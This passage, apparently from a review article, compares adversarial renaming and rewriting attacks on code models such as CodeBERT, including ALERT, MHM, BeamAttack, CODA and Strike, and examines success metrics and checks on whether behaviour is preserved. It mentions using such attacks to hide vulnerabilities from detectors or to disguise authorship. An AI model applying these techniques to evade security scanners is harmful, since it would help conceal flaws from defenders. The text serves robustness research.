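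The new copy of CodeBERT may not have caused the drop. Du and colleagues made small changes to the attack code to load their data, which could have introduced an error. The maximum input length may also have differed. Yang and colleagues raised it to 512 tokens, while Du and colleagues followed the fine-tuning settings of earlier work and don't state a length. If a model cuts off the end of a long program, renaming a variable there has no effect. To find the cause, someone would have to run the adapted attack code on the released models and the original attack code on the new ones.

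MHM's figures for clone detection moved the other way, from 20.05% with natural names to 47.13% with random ones. Both teams allowed 30 names per round and 100 rounds, so the names are the obvious explanation. But they may not account for all 27 points, because ALERT's result shifted by 13 points between the two papers even though its source of names stayed the same.

The re-run also gave different results for query counts. Yang and colleagues report that ALERT needed about half as many queries as MHM-NS, but in the re-run it needed 21% more than MHM. The success rates probably explain part of this difference. MHM could stop early more often once it was free to use any name, while ALERT failed more often than in its own paper and so had to run its query-intensive genetic stage more often.

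### New attacks and the attacks they replaced

ALERT and ACCENT are among several attacks that beat their predecessors in the papers that introduced them but did worse than them in other papers. Zhou and colleagues compared ACCENT with a version of MHM that they had adapted to code summarization, on five models, two languages and two limits on the number of renamed identifiers. ACCENT reduced summary quality more in 19 of the 20 comparisons. When Du and colleagues ran both attacks on code summarization, MHM did better than ACCENT on all three models, with 93.80% against 64.85% on CodeBERT.

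The re-run used different rules. In the ACCENT paper, both attacks could rename at most two or three identifiers, which suits an attack that carefully picks the most effective ones. MHM benefits from many rounds, which the re-run allowed. The victim models and the scoring also differed. Zhou and colleagues measured the average loss in BLEU, while the re-run counted the summaries whose BLEU score fell to zero. The two results are therefore compatible, but someone who had read only the ACCENT paper would have expected a different attack to win the re-run.

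Du and colleagues then proposed a new attack, BeamAttack. It groups identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in, such as `for`, `if` or `return`, and starts with the kinds where renaming had worked best in the re-run. At each step, it keeps the two to five most promising versions of the program rather than only one. Like ALERT, it takes candidate names from CodeBERT. BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 combinations of model, task and dataset, with an average relative gain of 20.85%.

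Three years later, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks again in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* and got the opposite ranking. Averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, BeamAttack succeeded on 14.16% of programs in clone detection and ALERT on 17.85%. In code summarization, the figures were 37.26% and 48.44%. CodeT5 had replaced PLBART as one of the three victim models, but Duan and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

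They found that the published BeamAttack code was incomplete. It needs programs whose identifiers are already sorted by statement type, but the code that does the sorting is missing, so they could not run BeamAttack on their vulnerability data at all. The released code for another recent attack, ITGen, covered only clone detection. Both attacks would count as available in a survey of code links.

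CODA has held up better. In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) observed that a search for new names has almost unlimited options, most of them useless. CODA narrows the options using the victim model's training data. It takes the model's second most likely answer for the target program and finds similar training programs with that answer. It then rewrites the target's loops, branches and calculations to resemble those programs, without changing what the code does, and finally borrows their variable names. CODA beat ALERT and an older attack called CARROT in all 15 combinations of task and model, for instance with 44.65% against ALERT's 27.79% in clone detection on CodeBERT.

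When Duan and colleagues re-ran the attacks on new copies of the models, CODA was still ahead of ALERT, but its success rates in clone detection were lower than those Tian and colleagues had reported. CODA averaged 24.55% over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 in the re-run. Tian and colleagues had reported 44.65% for CodeBERT and 42.07% for CodeT5, which would put the average over the three models at 28.9% or higher even if CODA had failed on every program with CodeGPT.

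The 2026 paper presents its own attack, Strike, which beat every baseline in all nine combinations of task and model, as new attacks usually do in the papers that introduce them. Strike has a language model insert harmless lines, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder statements, and then renames identifiers. It averaged 35.50% in clone detection, compared with 24.55% for CODA.

| Attack | In its own paper | In a later run by others |
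|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | ahead of adapted MHM in 19 of 20 comparisons | behind MHM in 7 of 9 (Du and colleagues) |
| ALERT | ahead of MHM-NS in 6 of 6 | behind MHM in 9 of 9 (Du and colleagues) |
| BeamAttack | ahead of ALERT in 18 of 18 | behind ALERT on average in both tasks tested (Duan and colleagues) |
| CODA | ahead of ALERT and CARROT in 15 of 15 | ahead of ALERT in both tasks tested, behind Strike (Duan and colleagues) |

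A new attack should sometimes beat older ones, since its designers know their weaknesses and an attack that beat nothing would be hard to publish. Beating older attacks in its own paper is therefore weak evidence that an attack is better in general. Three of the four attacks in the table lost their lead over an older attack when another team ran the comparison or when the older attack was run with its original names.

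MHM is missing from most of the later comparisons, including Strike's. Tian and colleagues left it out because earlier papers had shown it to be weaker than ALERT and CARROT. But one of the two papers they cite, the ALERT paper, had tested only MHM-NS, a restricted variant. The original MHM was the strongest attack in the re-run that Du and colleagues published the same year.

This omission makes it hard to see how much attacks have improved. In clone detection, Strike succeeded on 41.98% of programs with CodeBERT and 32.45% with CodeGPT. MHM, an attack from 2020, reached 47.13% and 43.90% in the 2023 re-run, on a dataset of the same name and size. This does not show that MHM is the better attack, because the two were probably tested on different copies of the models, and only Strike aims for natural-looking code. But if the goal is only to change the prediction, the figures show no sign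 of progress over six years.

### Who sets up the baselines

In all of these papers, the people who ran the older attacks had designed the new one. They usually took the older attacks' settings from the original papers and chose their own by experiment. Only the new attack then has settings that suit the models and data being tested, although reusing published settings looks fair and saves a lot of computing time.

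On CodeBERT, whether CODA beats ALERT depends on one setting, the number of similar training programs that CODA borrows from. CODA's average success rate was 28.08% with one such program, 46.33% with four, 73.04% with 64 and 76.38% with 128. ALERT averaged 38.48% on the same tasks, a little over half of CODA's rate with 64 programs. Tian and colleagues chose 64 after a preliminary experiment, to limit computation. They ran ALERT with its published settings and did not test whether more candidates or more genetic rounds would have helped it.

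BeamAttack had an advantage because its order of statement types came from experiments on the same three test sets that Du and colleagues then used to compare it with ALERT. BeamAttack still beat ALERT in their fairer comparison on three further datasets. On CodeBERT it led by 11.84% to 6.85% in clone detection and by 44.23% to 31.87% in code summarization. In vulnerability detection both attacks almost always failed.

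Whether BeamAttack improved on ALERT in clone detection on CodeBERT depends on which run of ALERT is the baseline. BeamAttack's 22.43% is well above the 14.48% that ALERT reached in the same study, but below the 27.79% in ALERT's own paper and slightly below the 23.20% of ALERT's greedy stage. No one has shown that either the 14.48% or the 27.79% is wrong.

Even settings that papers describe as standard can have an uncertain origin. Yang and colleagues had to choose MHM's limit of 100 rounds themselves. They tried the attack on 5% of their vulnerability test data and found that more than 95% of its successes came within that limit. If that sample was typical, the limit lowered MHM-NS's success rate on this task by at most about two points. They did not report the same check for the other two tasks. Du and colleagues also used 100 rounds but attributed the number to the original MHM paper.

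Baselines with the same name can differ between papers. CARROT, one of the two attacks compared with CODA, was also a baseline for GraphCodeAttack, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues. In vulnerability detection on CodeBERT, CARROT succeeded on 62.0% of programs in the GraphCodeAttack paper and 33.72% in the CODA paper. It was stronger than ALERT in one paper and weaker in the other. CARROT comes in several versions, and Nguyen and colleagues chose the one that renames identifiers at random because their attacker had no access to gradients. In the CODA paper, Tian and colleagues describe CARROT as an attack that uses gradients. Both teams also had to extend CARROT's code to other programming languages.

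Readers cannot always tell whether a baseline was run again. The success rates for ALERT in the CODA paper match those in the ALERT paper to the second decimal place in all six combinations that the papers share. Tian and colleagues write that they used ALERT's implementation, repeated every experiment ten times and reported the average. ALERT's genetic stage involves random choices, so averages over ten new runs would be very unlikely to match all six figures exactly. Tian and colleagues most likely copied the numbers. That would be reasonable if they attacked the models that Yang and colleagues had released, and the accuracies they list for the models also match those in the ALERT paper. However, their description suggests that they fine-tuned new copies. If so, ALERT and CODA attacked different models, and their success rates are not directly comparable.

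The Strike paper raises a similar question about its data. Duan and colleagues say that their programs for vulnerability detection come from Juliet, a suite of artificial test cases. They list 21,854 functions for training, 2,732 for testing and an accuracy of 63.76% for CodeBERT. But Yang and colleagues give the same three figures for Devign, which consists of functions from two real software projects. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the Strike paper probably describes the wrong dataset in one place. Until this is resolved, readers can't tell which earlier results to compare with Strike's success rate of 98.54% on this task.

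## How attack success is counted and why tasks give different numbers

Two teams that attack the same model on the same programs can still report different success rates, because the number of programs they divide by and the definition of a wrong answer vary between papers.

### One run, four success rates

Let N be the number of programs in the test set and C the number that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Of those C programs, R contain at least one identifier the attack may rename. The attack flips F of the correct predictions, and in V of those flips the altered program still behaves as before.

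The numbers in this example are invented. Of N = 1,000 programs, the model gets C = 620 right, and 31 of those have no renameable identifier, which leaves R = 589 to attack. The attack flips the prediction on F = 186 programs, but 62 of those no longer behave as they did before they were altered, which leaves V = 124 valid flips.

| What the rate measures | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| flips over all programs | F / N = 186 / 1,000 | 18.6% |
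| flips over correctly classified programs | F / C = 186 / 620 | 30.0% |
| flips over correctly classified programs with a renameable identifier | F / R = 186 / 589 | 31.6% |
| valid flips over correctly classified programs | V / C = 124 / 620 | 20.0% |

F / N is also the loss of accuracy in percentage points, because the attack skips programs that the model already gets wrong. Here, accuracy falls from 62.0% to 43.4%. Dividing that loss by the clean accuracy gives F / C, so readers can convert one rate into the other if the paper states the clean accuracy. To calculate F / R, they also need the number of programs without a renameable identifier.

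Yang and colleagues use F / R. They report a 53.62% attack success rate for vulnerability detection on CodeBERT. Because the model's clean accuracy is 63.76%, the successful attacks cover at most 34% of all test functions. Du and colleagues also use F / R for renaming attacks, but their StyleTransfer attack needs no identifiers, so its denominator can include programs that the renaming attacks skipped.

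R also depends on what an attack may rename. ALERT renames only local variables, while ACCENT also renames functions, so a short function without local variables would be left out for ALERT but included for ACCENT.

Some studies count every changed prediction, including changes from wrong to right, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Asgari and colleagues found three papers that report a "prediction change percentage". If the rewrites in the example also changed the prediction for 50 of the 380 programs that the model got wrong, 23.6% of all predictions would have changed.

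V / C is the most informative of the four rates about robustness because it excludes programs whose behavior changed, for which a different answer may be correct. But it probably understates how often an attack could succeed if it kept searching after an invalid flip. This search stopped at the first flip, valid or not. If it had continued, it might have found valid replacements for some of the 62 invalid programs.

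### Success criteria by task

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted label, which is easy to check. In vulnerability detection, the usual success rate therefore counts both vulnerable functions that the model labels clean and clean functions that it labels vulnerable. Only the first kind of error helps someone hide a security flaw, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that flaws are easy to hide.

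Summaries have no label, so researchers usually score their overlap with a reference summary, using BLEU. For each length n from one to four words, let pₙ be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. The scale runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap, according to Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, though papers on code models usually multiply the score by 100. Google Cloud also warns that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences, which can score very low even if they capture most of the meaning. Code summaries are often single sentences.

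Du and colleagues count an attack on a summary as successful if the BLEU score falls to zero. TextAttack's *minimize bleu*, a setting in a software library for attacking language models, has the same default target. Depending on how BLEU is calculated, a correct summary can score zero, although Du and colleagues take zero to mean that the summary does not match the reference at all. Suppose the reference is "returns the number of open files" and the model writes "gets the count of open files". The two share no four-word sequence, so p₄, the precision for four-word sequences, is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Many implementations avoid this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values. A score of zero is therefore a stricter criterion with smoothing than without it, when a harmless change of wording may be enough. Du and colleagues do not mention smoothing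 in their description of the metric.

Zhou and colleagues report a "success rate" for ACCENT without counting successes. If B is the average BLEU score before the attack and B′ the score after it, their formula is

success rate = (B − B′) / B × (altered programs that compile ÷ all altered programs).

On Java programs, ACCENT lowered the score of an LSTM model from 35.47 to 13.08, a relative loss of 63.12%. The success rate is this relative loss multiplied by the share of altered programs that compile. All of ACCENT's altered programs compiled, so its success rate is also 63.12%. A random renaming attack lowered the score to 24.34, a loss of 31.38%, but only 30.82% of its programs compiled, so its success rate is 9.67%. Neither success rate is the share of programs on which the attack worked. ACCENT's rate could mean that every summary lost about 63% of its score, or that 63% of the summaries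 lost their whole score and the rest lost nothing.

The relative loss also depends on the model's score before the attack. ACCENT left the LSTM model and a transformer with nearly the same score, 13.08 and 13.23. But the transformer had started higher, at 44.58, so the attack's success rate against it is higher, at 70.32%. This makes the transformer look less robust, although its summaries after the attack were about as good as the LSTM's. Zhou and colleagues publish the scores before and after each attack, so readers can check the results. For one model on Python, ACCENT's result is 61.39% in their table but 37.77% in their text, which is the figure for the baseline attack. The BLEU scores confirm the figure in the table.

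In *CodeAttack*, Jha and Reddy (2022) count an attack as successful if it lowers the quality of the model's output by at least a set amount, φ. They attacked models that repair, translate or summarize code. Their edits can add or delete an operator, so they do not always preserve the code's behaviour. For repair and translation, they measured quality with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares the structure of the code. On code repair with CodeT5, the attack succeeded on 99.36% of programs, but the average score fell by only 7.92 points, from 61.13 to 53.21. An older attack, TextFooler, succeeded on only 38.70% of programs on code translation with GraphCodeBERT, yet the average score fell by 20.29 points. These success rates are hard to interpret because the paper's main text does not give the value of φ.

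Code search adds another complication because an attacker can alter the competing snippets and leave the correct one unchanged. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) renames identifiers in irrelevant snippets so that the snippets rank higher for a chosen query. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1/rank over all queries, where rank is the position of the correct snippet. If the correct snippet slips from first to second place, the score for that query falls from 1 to 0.5.

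The same attack can look devastating or mild depending on the measure and the set-up:

- It increased the similarity between query and irrelevant snippet in about 99% of 10,000 pairs from one dataset.
- When Wang and colleagues altered a tenth of the irrelevant snippets in each query's own pool, MRR fell by 72 to 78 points on a scale of 100.
- When 20 queries shared a pool of 500 snippets, altering five snippets lowered MRR by only 4 to 6 points.
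- With 20 altered snippets in the shared pool, the model Nomic-embed-code lost 14.4 points of MRR, but the correct snippet was still among its top five results for 95% of queries, the same share as before.

The ranking of models can depend on whether the drop in score is measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. When the attack altered a tenth of each pool, CodeT5+ lost the fewest points of MRR (72.29) and Voyage-code-3 lost the most (77.54), but CodeT5+ lost 98% of its original score and Voyage-code-3 lost 89%.

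For generated code, researchers can run unit tests, which check whether a program gives the expected output for chosen inputs. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes all the tests. Asgari and colleagues list only one paper that uses pass@1 and a "robust" version of it. Unlike BLEU, unit tests do not penalize a program for wording that differs from the reference. But a model that generates code with some randomness may produce a program that passes on one run and one that fails on the next without any attack, so researchers also have to repeat the original prompt to see how often that happens.

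### Are generation models less robust?

Du and colleagues conclude that models are less robust on generation tasks than on classification tasks. Across five attacks on three models, they found an average attack success rate of 52.25% for code summarization, 24.39% for clone detection and 22.62% for vulnerability detection. Summarization had the highest rate in 12 of the 15 attack-model pairs. All three datasets are in Java, so the programming language does not explain the gap.

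The conclusion still does not follow, because the success criteria differ. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, whereas an attack on a summarizer succeeds when the summary's BLEU score falls to zero. If zero meant a complete mismatch, this criterion would be demanding and the high success rate more striking. But if the scores were not smoothed, a small change of wording could have brought many summaries to zero. Before the attacks, the classifiers scored between 96% and 99.5%, while the summaries averaged only 15 to 19 BLEU points out of 100, so many of them probably overlapped little with the reference summaries to begin with. Du and colleagues say they skipped examples the model had got wrong, but do not explain what counts as wrong for a summary.

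Names also matter more for summaries than for the other two tasks. A function's name often states its purpose, and a good summary may repeat it. In a separate experiment on CodeBERT, Du and colleagues let MHM change only method names and parameters. In the more permissive of two settings, its success rate was 88.81% for summarization, 17.90% for clone detection and 19.81% for vulnerability detection. When MHM could change only names in one type of statement, such as `return` or `for`, its success rate for summarization was between 27% and 35%. A changed summary may therefore be a reasonable response to a changed name, as with `avg_velocity` renamed to `density`, rather than a weakness in the model.

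StyleTransfer provides a useful check because it changes statements and keeps the names. Averaging the results over the three models separately for renaming attacks and StyleTransfer gives:

| | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four renaming attacks | 30.4% | 23.6% | 61.1% |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% |

Under StyleTransfer, summarization is no easier to attack than vulnerability detection. It is easier to attack than clone detection, but Du and colleagues suspect this is because clone detectors learn in training to ignore such rewrites, since clones often differ in these ways. The large gap in the overall averages comes from renaming.

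These results show that renaming often removes the measured overlap between a summary and its reference, but not that generation models in general are less robust, especially as summarization is the only generation task in the study. A better test would score the same summaries at several thresholds and have people judge which ones had become wrong. It would also have to separate informative names from uninformative ones.

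### Clean accuracy, classes, length and queries

Even when studies use the same formula and success criterion, several properties of the task affect the attack success rate. Clean accuracy sets an upper limit on F / N, because an attack can only flip answers that were originally correct. It also affects F / C less directly, because a model that is only slightly more accurate than chance probably gives many of its correct answers with low confidence, and a small change can flip them.

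A simplified calculation shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose a model reliably answers some yes-or-no questions correctly and answers the rest at random, with an even chance of being right. At 63.76% accuracy, it would reliably answer about 28% of the questions and get another 36% right by chance, so chance would account for more than half of its correct answers. At 98.70%, CodeBERT's accuracy in the vulnerability test by Du and colleagues, chance would account for just over 1% of correct answers.

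The fall in ALERT's success rate from 53.62% to 4.23% in the re-run fits this pattern. But accuracy is not the only influence, since MHM still succeeded on 57.12% of programs against the more accurate model.

With more classes, an attack has more wrong answers it can push the model towards. In a yes-or-no task, the attack has to push the model's confidence in the correct answer below 50%. With 70 possible authors, the model might pick the right one with 30% confidence, and the attack succeeds as soon as any of the other 69 overtakes it. More classes should therefore make attacks easier, other things being equal. But tasks usually differ in other ways too, and against CodeBERT, ALERT succeeded less often on authorship attribution (35.78%) than on vulnerability detection (53.62%). Neither Yang and colleagues nor Du and colleagues varied the number of classes while keeping the programs the same.

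Longer programs usually contain more identifiers, which gives a renaming attack more chances to succeed. Du and colleagues found that success rates generally rose with the number of identifiers. If each identifier independently gave an attack a 5% chance of success, the attack would succeed on about 10% of programs with two identifiers and 40% of programs with ten. A dataset of long functions can therefore produce a higher success rate than a dataset of short ones, even if the model is equally sensitive to each name.

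The extra chances require more queries. A search that tries 30 names for each of ten identifiers may need 300 queries, plus those it uses to rank the identifiers. With a budget of 100, the attack will fail on some programs that it could have flipped with more queries. Average query counts are a poor substitute for a fixed budget because they partly reflect the success rate. In the re-run, attacks used about 366 queries per program on summarization and more than 1,000 on each of the other tasks, which Du and colleagues attribute to the higher success rate on summarization. The low query count is therefore not separate evidence that summaries are easier to attack.

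Query counts can also leave out much of an attacker's work. Wang and colleagues prepared their altered snippets on CodeT5+, a model they could inspect, and then tried them on Voyage-code-3, a commercial model. For 1,000 query–snippet pairs, they needed 1,000 calls to the commercial model. CodeAttack, which searches by calling the target model directly, needed 10.8 million. The difference matters to someone who pays for each call, but the count of 1,000 excludes the computation on CodeT5+.

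### How much sampling error to expect

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n programs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin describes how much the rate could vary if a team drew another sample of similar programs. It shrinks slowly, so halving it takes four times as many programs. At a success rate of 30%, the test sets discussed so far give these margins:

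| Programs | Number | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution, all test files | 132 | ±7.8 points |
| Authorship attribution, denominator implied by the published rates | 109 | ±8.6 points |
| Devign, functions that CodeBERT classified correctly | about 1,740 | ±2.2 points |
| A test set of 4,000 attacked programs | 4,000 | ±1.4 points |

All six rates that Yang and colleagues report for authorship attribution are whole multiples of 1/109, so they evidently divided by 109 instead of 132. On CodeBERT, ALERT's 35.78% is 39 of 109 files, and MHM-NS's 19.27% is 21 of 109. ALERT's lead of 16.51 percentage points is a difference of 18 files. Its genetic stage raised the rate from 30.28% to 35.78%, a gain of six files.

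Such a small sample can still support a comparison if both attacks are run on the same files. The comparison then depends on how many files only one of the attacks could flip, which readers can work out from results for each file but not from two separate success rates.

The formula treats programs as independent, so the true margin is wider if a test set contains many near-copies or several files by the same author. It also leaves out variation between trained copies of a model, which a larger test set would not remove.

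### Comparisons that hold across tasks

Rankings within a task are safer to compare than the rates themselves, because all the attacks are run on the same model and programs and judged by the same success criterion. In the re-run, MHM succeeded more often than WIR-Random in all nine combinations of model and task, even though success means something different in summarization than in clone detection. The order of ACCENT and WIR-Random depended on the task. ACCENT succeeded more often than WIR-Random on all three models in vulnerability detection, but less often on all three in summarization.

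Plotting the success rate against the number of queries would make such rankings fairer. The curves would show, for example, whether MHM already had a higher success rate than WIR-Random after 100 or 200 queries. Researchers could also compare the shapes of the curves across tasks, such as whether most successes come early or the rate is still rising at the query limit. The heights of the curves would still depend on each task's success criterion.

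Averages over several tasks have the same problem. MHM's overall rate of 57.83% combines 45.64% for clone detection, 37.30% for vulnerability detection and 90.56% for summarization. A different BLEU threshold could change the overall rate considerably, even with the same attack and models. Yang and colleagues report an average of 39.06% for ALERT on CodeBERT, which covers only classification tasks but gives 109 authorship files the same weight as almost 3,900 pairs of Java methods.

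## Checks on whether the altered programs still behave the same

In the invented example of the previous section, a third of the flips came from programs that no longer behaved as before. Attack papers seldom measure this share for their own attacks. Yang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues do not report compiling or running their altered programs. Zhou and colleagues at least counted how many of ACCENT's programs compile. The studies that checked more closely found that rewrites meant to preserve a program's behavior often change it.

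### An audit of 39 published transformations

The most thorough check was a by-product of work on making vulnerability detectors more accurate. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) wanted to run detectors on several rewritten copies of each function and combine the results. They needed transformations that don't change what the code does, and looked for them in published work.

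Hort and colleagues found 28 publications with 94 different transformations. Nine publications shared no code. Of the other 19, six handle C or C++, the languages of the Devign functions used in the audit, according to the paper's table (the text gives seven in one place). Hort and colleagues then dropped publications that offered only one transformation, to get more out of each repository they had to adapt. This removed MHM and ALERT, so the audit covers neither attack. Four repositories remained: NatGen, RoPGen, LimitsOfML4Vuln and CodeImitator, the code for the authorship attack by Quiring and colleagues.

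These four supplied 39 transformations that Hort and colleagues could apply to Devign. They ran each one and read up to 20 of the resulting functions. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what a function does, including all of those from NatGen.

One faulty transformation moves the declaration of a variable into the loop that uses it. A simplified version of the error looks like this. The original code declares `i` once and uses it in two loops:

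```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

After the transformation, `i` exists only inside the first loop, and the second loop refers to a variable that nobody has defined:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

A compiler would normally catch this. Another failure involved RoPGen's variable renaming, which made no allowance for the assembly code in some Devign functions.

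These errors may not have affected the original studies. RoPGen and CodeImitator were tools for authorship attribution, and programs written for a coding contest seldom contain assembly code. Hort and colleagues suggest that the edge cases arose because the datasets differ. The audit therefore shows that a transformation can be safe on one dataset and unsafe on another, but not that the published results are wrong.

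A single bad function was enough to exclude a transformation, whether it fails always or only occasionally, so excluding 23 of 39 transformations does not mean that 59% of altered programs are broken. The check could also miss rare failures. If 20 functions are read, a transformation that breaks one function in 20 would go undetected about 36% of the time. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might expose further faults in the 16 transformations they kept.

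Some of CodeImitator's transformations were unusable on Devign even though their code was correct. Some need a second file that shows the style to imitate, which Devign does not provide. Others work on whole files, for example by adding imports or changing the main function, but each Devign example is a single function. An outside team testing a published attack on a standard dataset may therefore have to rewrite part of the attack, and the results then depend on the rewritten version.

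### Why the sound transformations flipped half the predictions

Hort and colleagues applied the 16 remaining transformations to the 2,732 functions in Devign's test set and compared the predictions of two detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, before and after. The prediction changed from vulnerable to not vulnerable in 25% of cases and the other way in 24%, for a total of 49%.

This figure is not an attack success rate, because it includes predictions that went from wrong to right and nobody searched for rewrites that would fool the detectors. Most of the rewrites were also trivial. Four of the 16 transformations, which alter whitespace, comments and dead code, apply to every function. The average function allowed 6.3 transformations, so those four account for nearly two thirds of the altered copies. Several others rarely applied, some to only three functions.

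The detectors in this study were weak even on the original functions. VulBERTa classified 64.71% of them correctly and PLBART 61.79%, while always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 54%. If many of a model's answers are guesses, they may change with each rewrite. Low accuracy does not by itself cause flips, though, since a model that always gives the same answer never flips.

Suppose again, as in the previous section's simplified calculation, that each detector always classifies some functions correctly and the rest at random, this time with a new random answer for every altered copy. VulBERTa would then answer at random on about 71% of functions and change its answer on half of those, or 35% of the total. PLBART would change its answer on 38%. Random answers could therefore account for much of the 49%, but not all of it.

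The accuracy figures also suggest that the detectors were not just guessing afresh on each altered copy. If they had been, a majority vote over the original and its altered copies should have been roughly as accurate as the original prediction. The vote was right about 51% of the time for VulBERTa and 48% for PLBART, which is worse than always answering "not vulnerable". The rewrites evidently removed most of the detectors' ability to classify the code. Perhaps the detectors rely heavily on layout and comments, which would be a real lack of robustness. Or the transformation tools may have put the code into a format absent from the detectors' training data. Passing the original functions through the same tools without applying any transformation would help to separate these explanations, but Hort and colleagues do not report such a test.

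### What each kind of check can miss

Researchers have five main ways to check an altered program, and each leaves something out.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | the text follows the grammar of the language | undefined names, wrong types, any change in behaviour |
| Compiling | names and types also fit together | changes in behaviour; code that did not compile originally cannot be checked |
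| Running tests | the output is the same for the tested inputs | differences on all other inputs |
| Manual inspection | a reader found no difference | subtle errors, and errors outside the sample |
| Ratings of naturalness | the code looks plausible | whether the program works |

Consider two lines of C that make room for a copy of a string `s`:

```c
len = strlen(s);
buf = malloc(len + 1);
```

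Suppose a function sets `len`, initially zero, to the length of a string and then allocates `len + 1` bytes for `buf`. If a rewrite swaps those two lines, the program still parses and compiles, but `buf` has room for only one byte, so copying any non-empty string into it writes past the end. A test with an empty string would still pass. Because the rewrite has made a safe function vulnerable, a vulnerability detector should change its prediction.

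Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, includes this kind of reordering. It prompts a language model to swap only statements that do not depend on each other, then discards any result that fails to parse. Parsing does not show whether the language model followed the instruction, so Duan and colleagues added static checks for each kind of rewrite. They also ran the programs in their vulnerability data that they describe as executable Juliet test cases. For clone detection and code summarization, where most examples are isolated snippets, they ran no programs and do not claim formal equivalence.

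CodeAttack did not use even a parser to check its altered programs, and many of them seem to have had invalid syntax. Jha and Reddy could not compile their snippets, so they asked three people to judge the syntax of a sample of altered programs. The judges found correct syntax in 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76.19% of the Python programs. The Python figure equals 16 out of 21, so each percentage is probably based on only about 20 programs. If the Java sample is typical, the attack's success rate of 99.36% on Java code repair overstates the share of programs for which it found a valid adversarial example.

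Correct syntax would not have guaranteed the same behaviour either. In one of the paper's C# examples, CodeAttack changes the type `byte` to `bytes`. The line still parses, but C# has no built-in type of that name. Jha and Reddy wanted small, typo-like edits and required the altered code to resemble the original, not to behave identically. They note that a model could avoid such attacks by compiling or running the code first.

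Compiling is a stronger check, but many datasets do not allow it. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, parsed altered versions of 5,000 C and C++ functions but could test compilation for only 1,434 of them. In that subset, 90.9% of the programs with a renamed identifier still compiled, although renaming is supposed to be the safest of the common transformations. The other edits, which put text into comments, inactive preprocessor sections or branches that never run, did not break compilation. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the programs behave identically when run.

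### Compiling every file and reading a hundred

Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked the altered programs in *NATGVD* with a compiler and manual inspection. Their attack, NatGVD, targets vulnerability detectors that represent a program as a graph, for instance of which statements depend on which. Renaming a variable hardly changes such a graph, so NatGVD rewrites statements instead. It splits assignments and conditions, converts between `for` and `while` loops, and negates conditions while swapping their branches. The attack got 53.04% of correctly detected vulnerabilities past ReVeal, a graph-based detector, but only about 2% past LineVul, which reads code as text.

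NatGVD skips functions that the Clang compiler cannot parse, which leaves 81% to 85% of the vulnerabilities that the detectors had found. It also checks whether each rewrite is safe at that point in the code. For example, it does not turn `f() < x` into `x > f()`, because calling `f` might change `x`.

Rath and colleagues then tried to compile the altered files. They report that every file made from a Devign function compiled, but they give no result for the files from their other dataset, Big-Vul. They also do not explain in the main text how they compiled single functions that may depend on definitions elsewhere in a project. Two of the researchers compared 100 randomly chosen altered files with the originals and found no change in behaviour.

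That is better evidence than most attack papers offer, but it doesn't rule out errors. If 100 randomly chosen files contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). For one detector alone, the attack produced 28,828 altered files from 178 functions, and 3% of those would be more than 800. The failure rate for any single kind of rewrite could be much higher. If the sample had been spread evenly over the seven kinds in the paper's table, each would have had about 14 files, and a failure rate of 19% could have gone unnoticed.

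The sample also came from all altered files, not just those that changed a detector's answer. Broken programs may be overrepresented among these successes, because the detector's new answer can be correct if the rewrite removed a flaw. It is therefore best to check a success rate on the successful examples.

### When the correct answer changes

A program can behave exactly as before and still need a different label. How likely this is depends on the task.

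Renaming is easiest to justify in vulnerability detection, because changing a buffer's name does not remove a buffer overflow. Other transformations need more care. One of the 94 that Hort and colleagues collected adds checks on a function's inputs, which can remove a vulnerability, since a missing input check is often the cause. Any error in the original label also carries over to the rewritten program, which matters for datasets such as Devign that contain label errors.

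In clone detection, the label depends on what the two programs do, so it stays correct if altering them doesn't change their behaviour. Duan and colleagues alter only one program in each pair.

Authorship attribution is harder because the label depends on style. CODA, the attack by Tian and colleagues, borrows loop structures and variable names from another author's programs. It succeeded on 79% to 97% of files, depending on the model. The label is still correct, because the original programmer wrote the underlying program, but the altered file may contain little evidence of who that was. A human expert might also name the other author. The attack therefore works as a way to disguise code, but its success rate is a much weaker measure of whether a model recognizes style correctly.

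For summarization and method naming, renaming can change the best answer, as with `avg_velocity` and `density`. After ALERT changes `buffer` to `queue`, a model asked to name the function `buffer_empty` might reasonably suggest `queue_empty`. Attack papers usually still keep the old answer. Duan and colleagues, for example, leave the reference summary unchanged. Code search has a similar problem, since a snippet with less informative names may actually be a worse match for a natural-language query.

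Code repair and translation raise a problem that is easier to fix. Jha and Reddy compare the model's output with the original reference both before and after the attack. If the attack renames a variable and the model uses the new name in its translation, the output differs from the reference and can score lower even though it is correct. Renaming the variable in the reference too would remove this error. Running tests on the output would avoid comparing names.

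### Whether adversarial examples have to look natural

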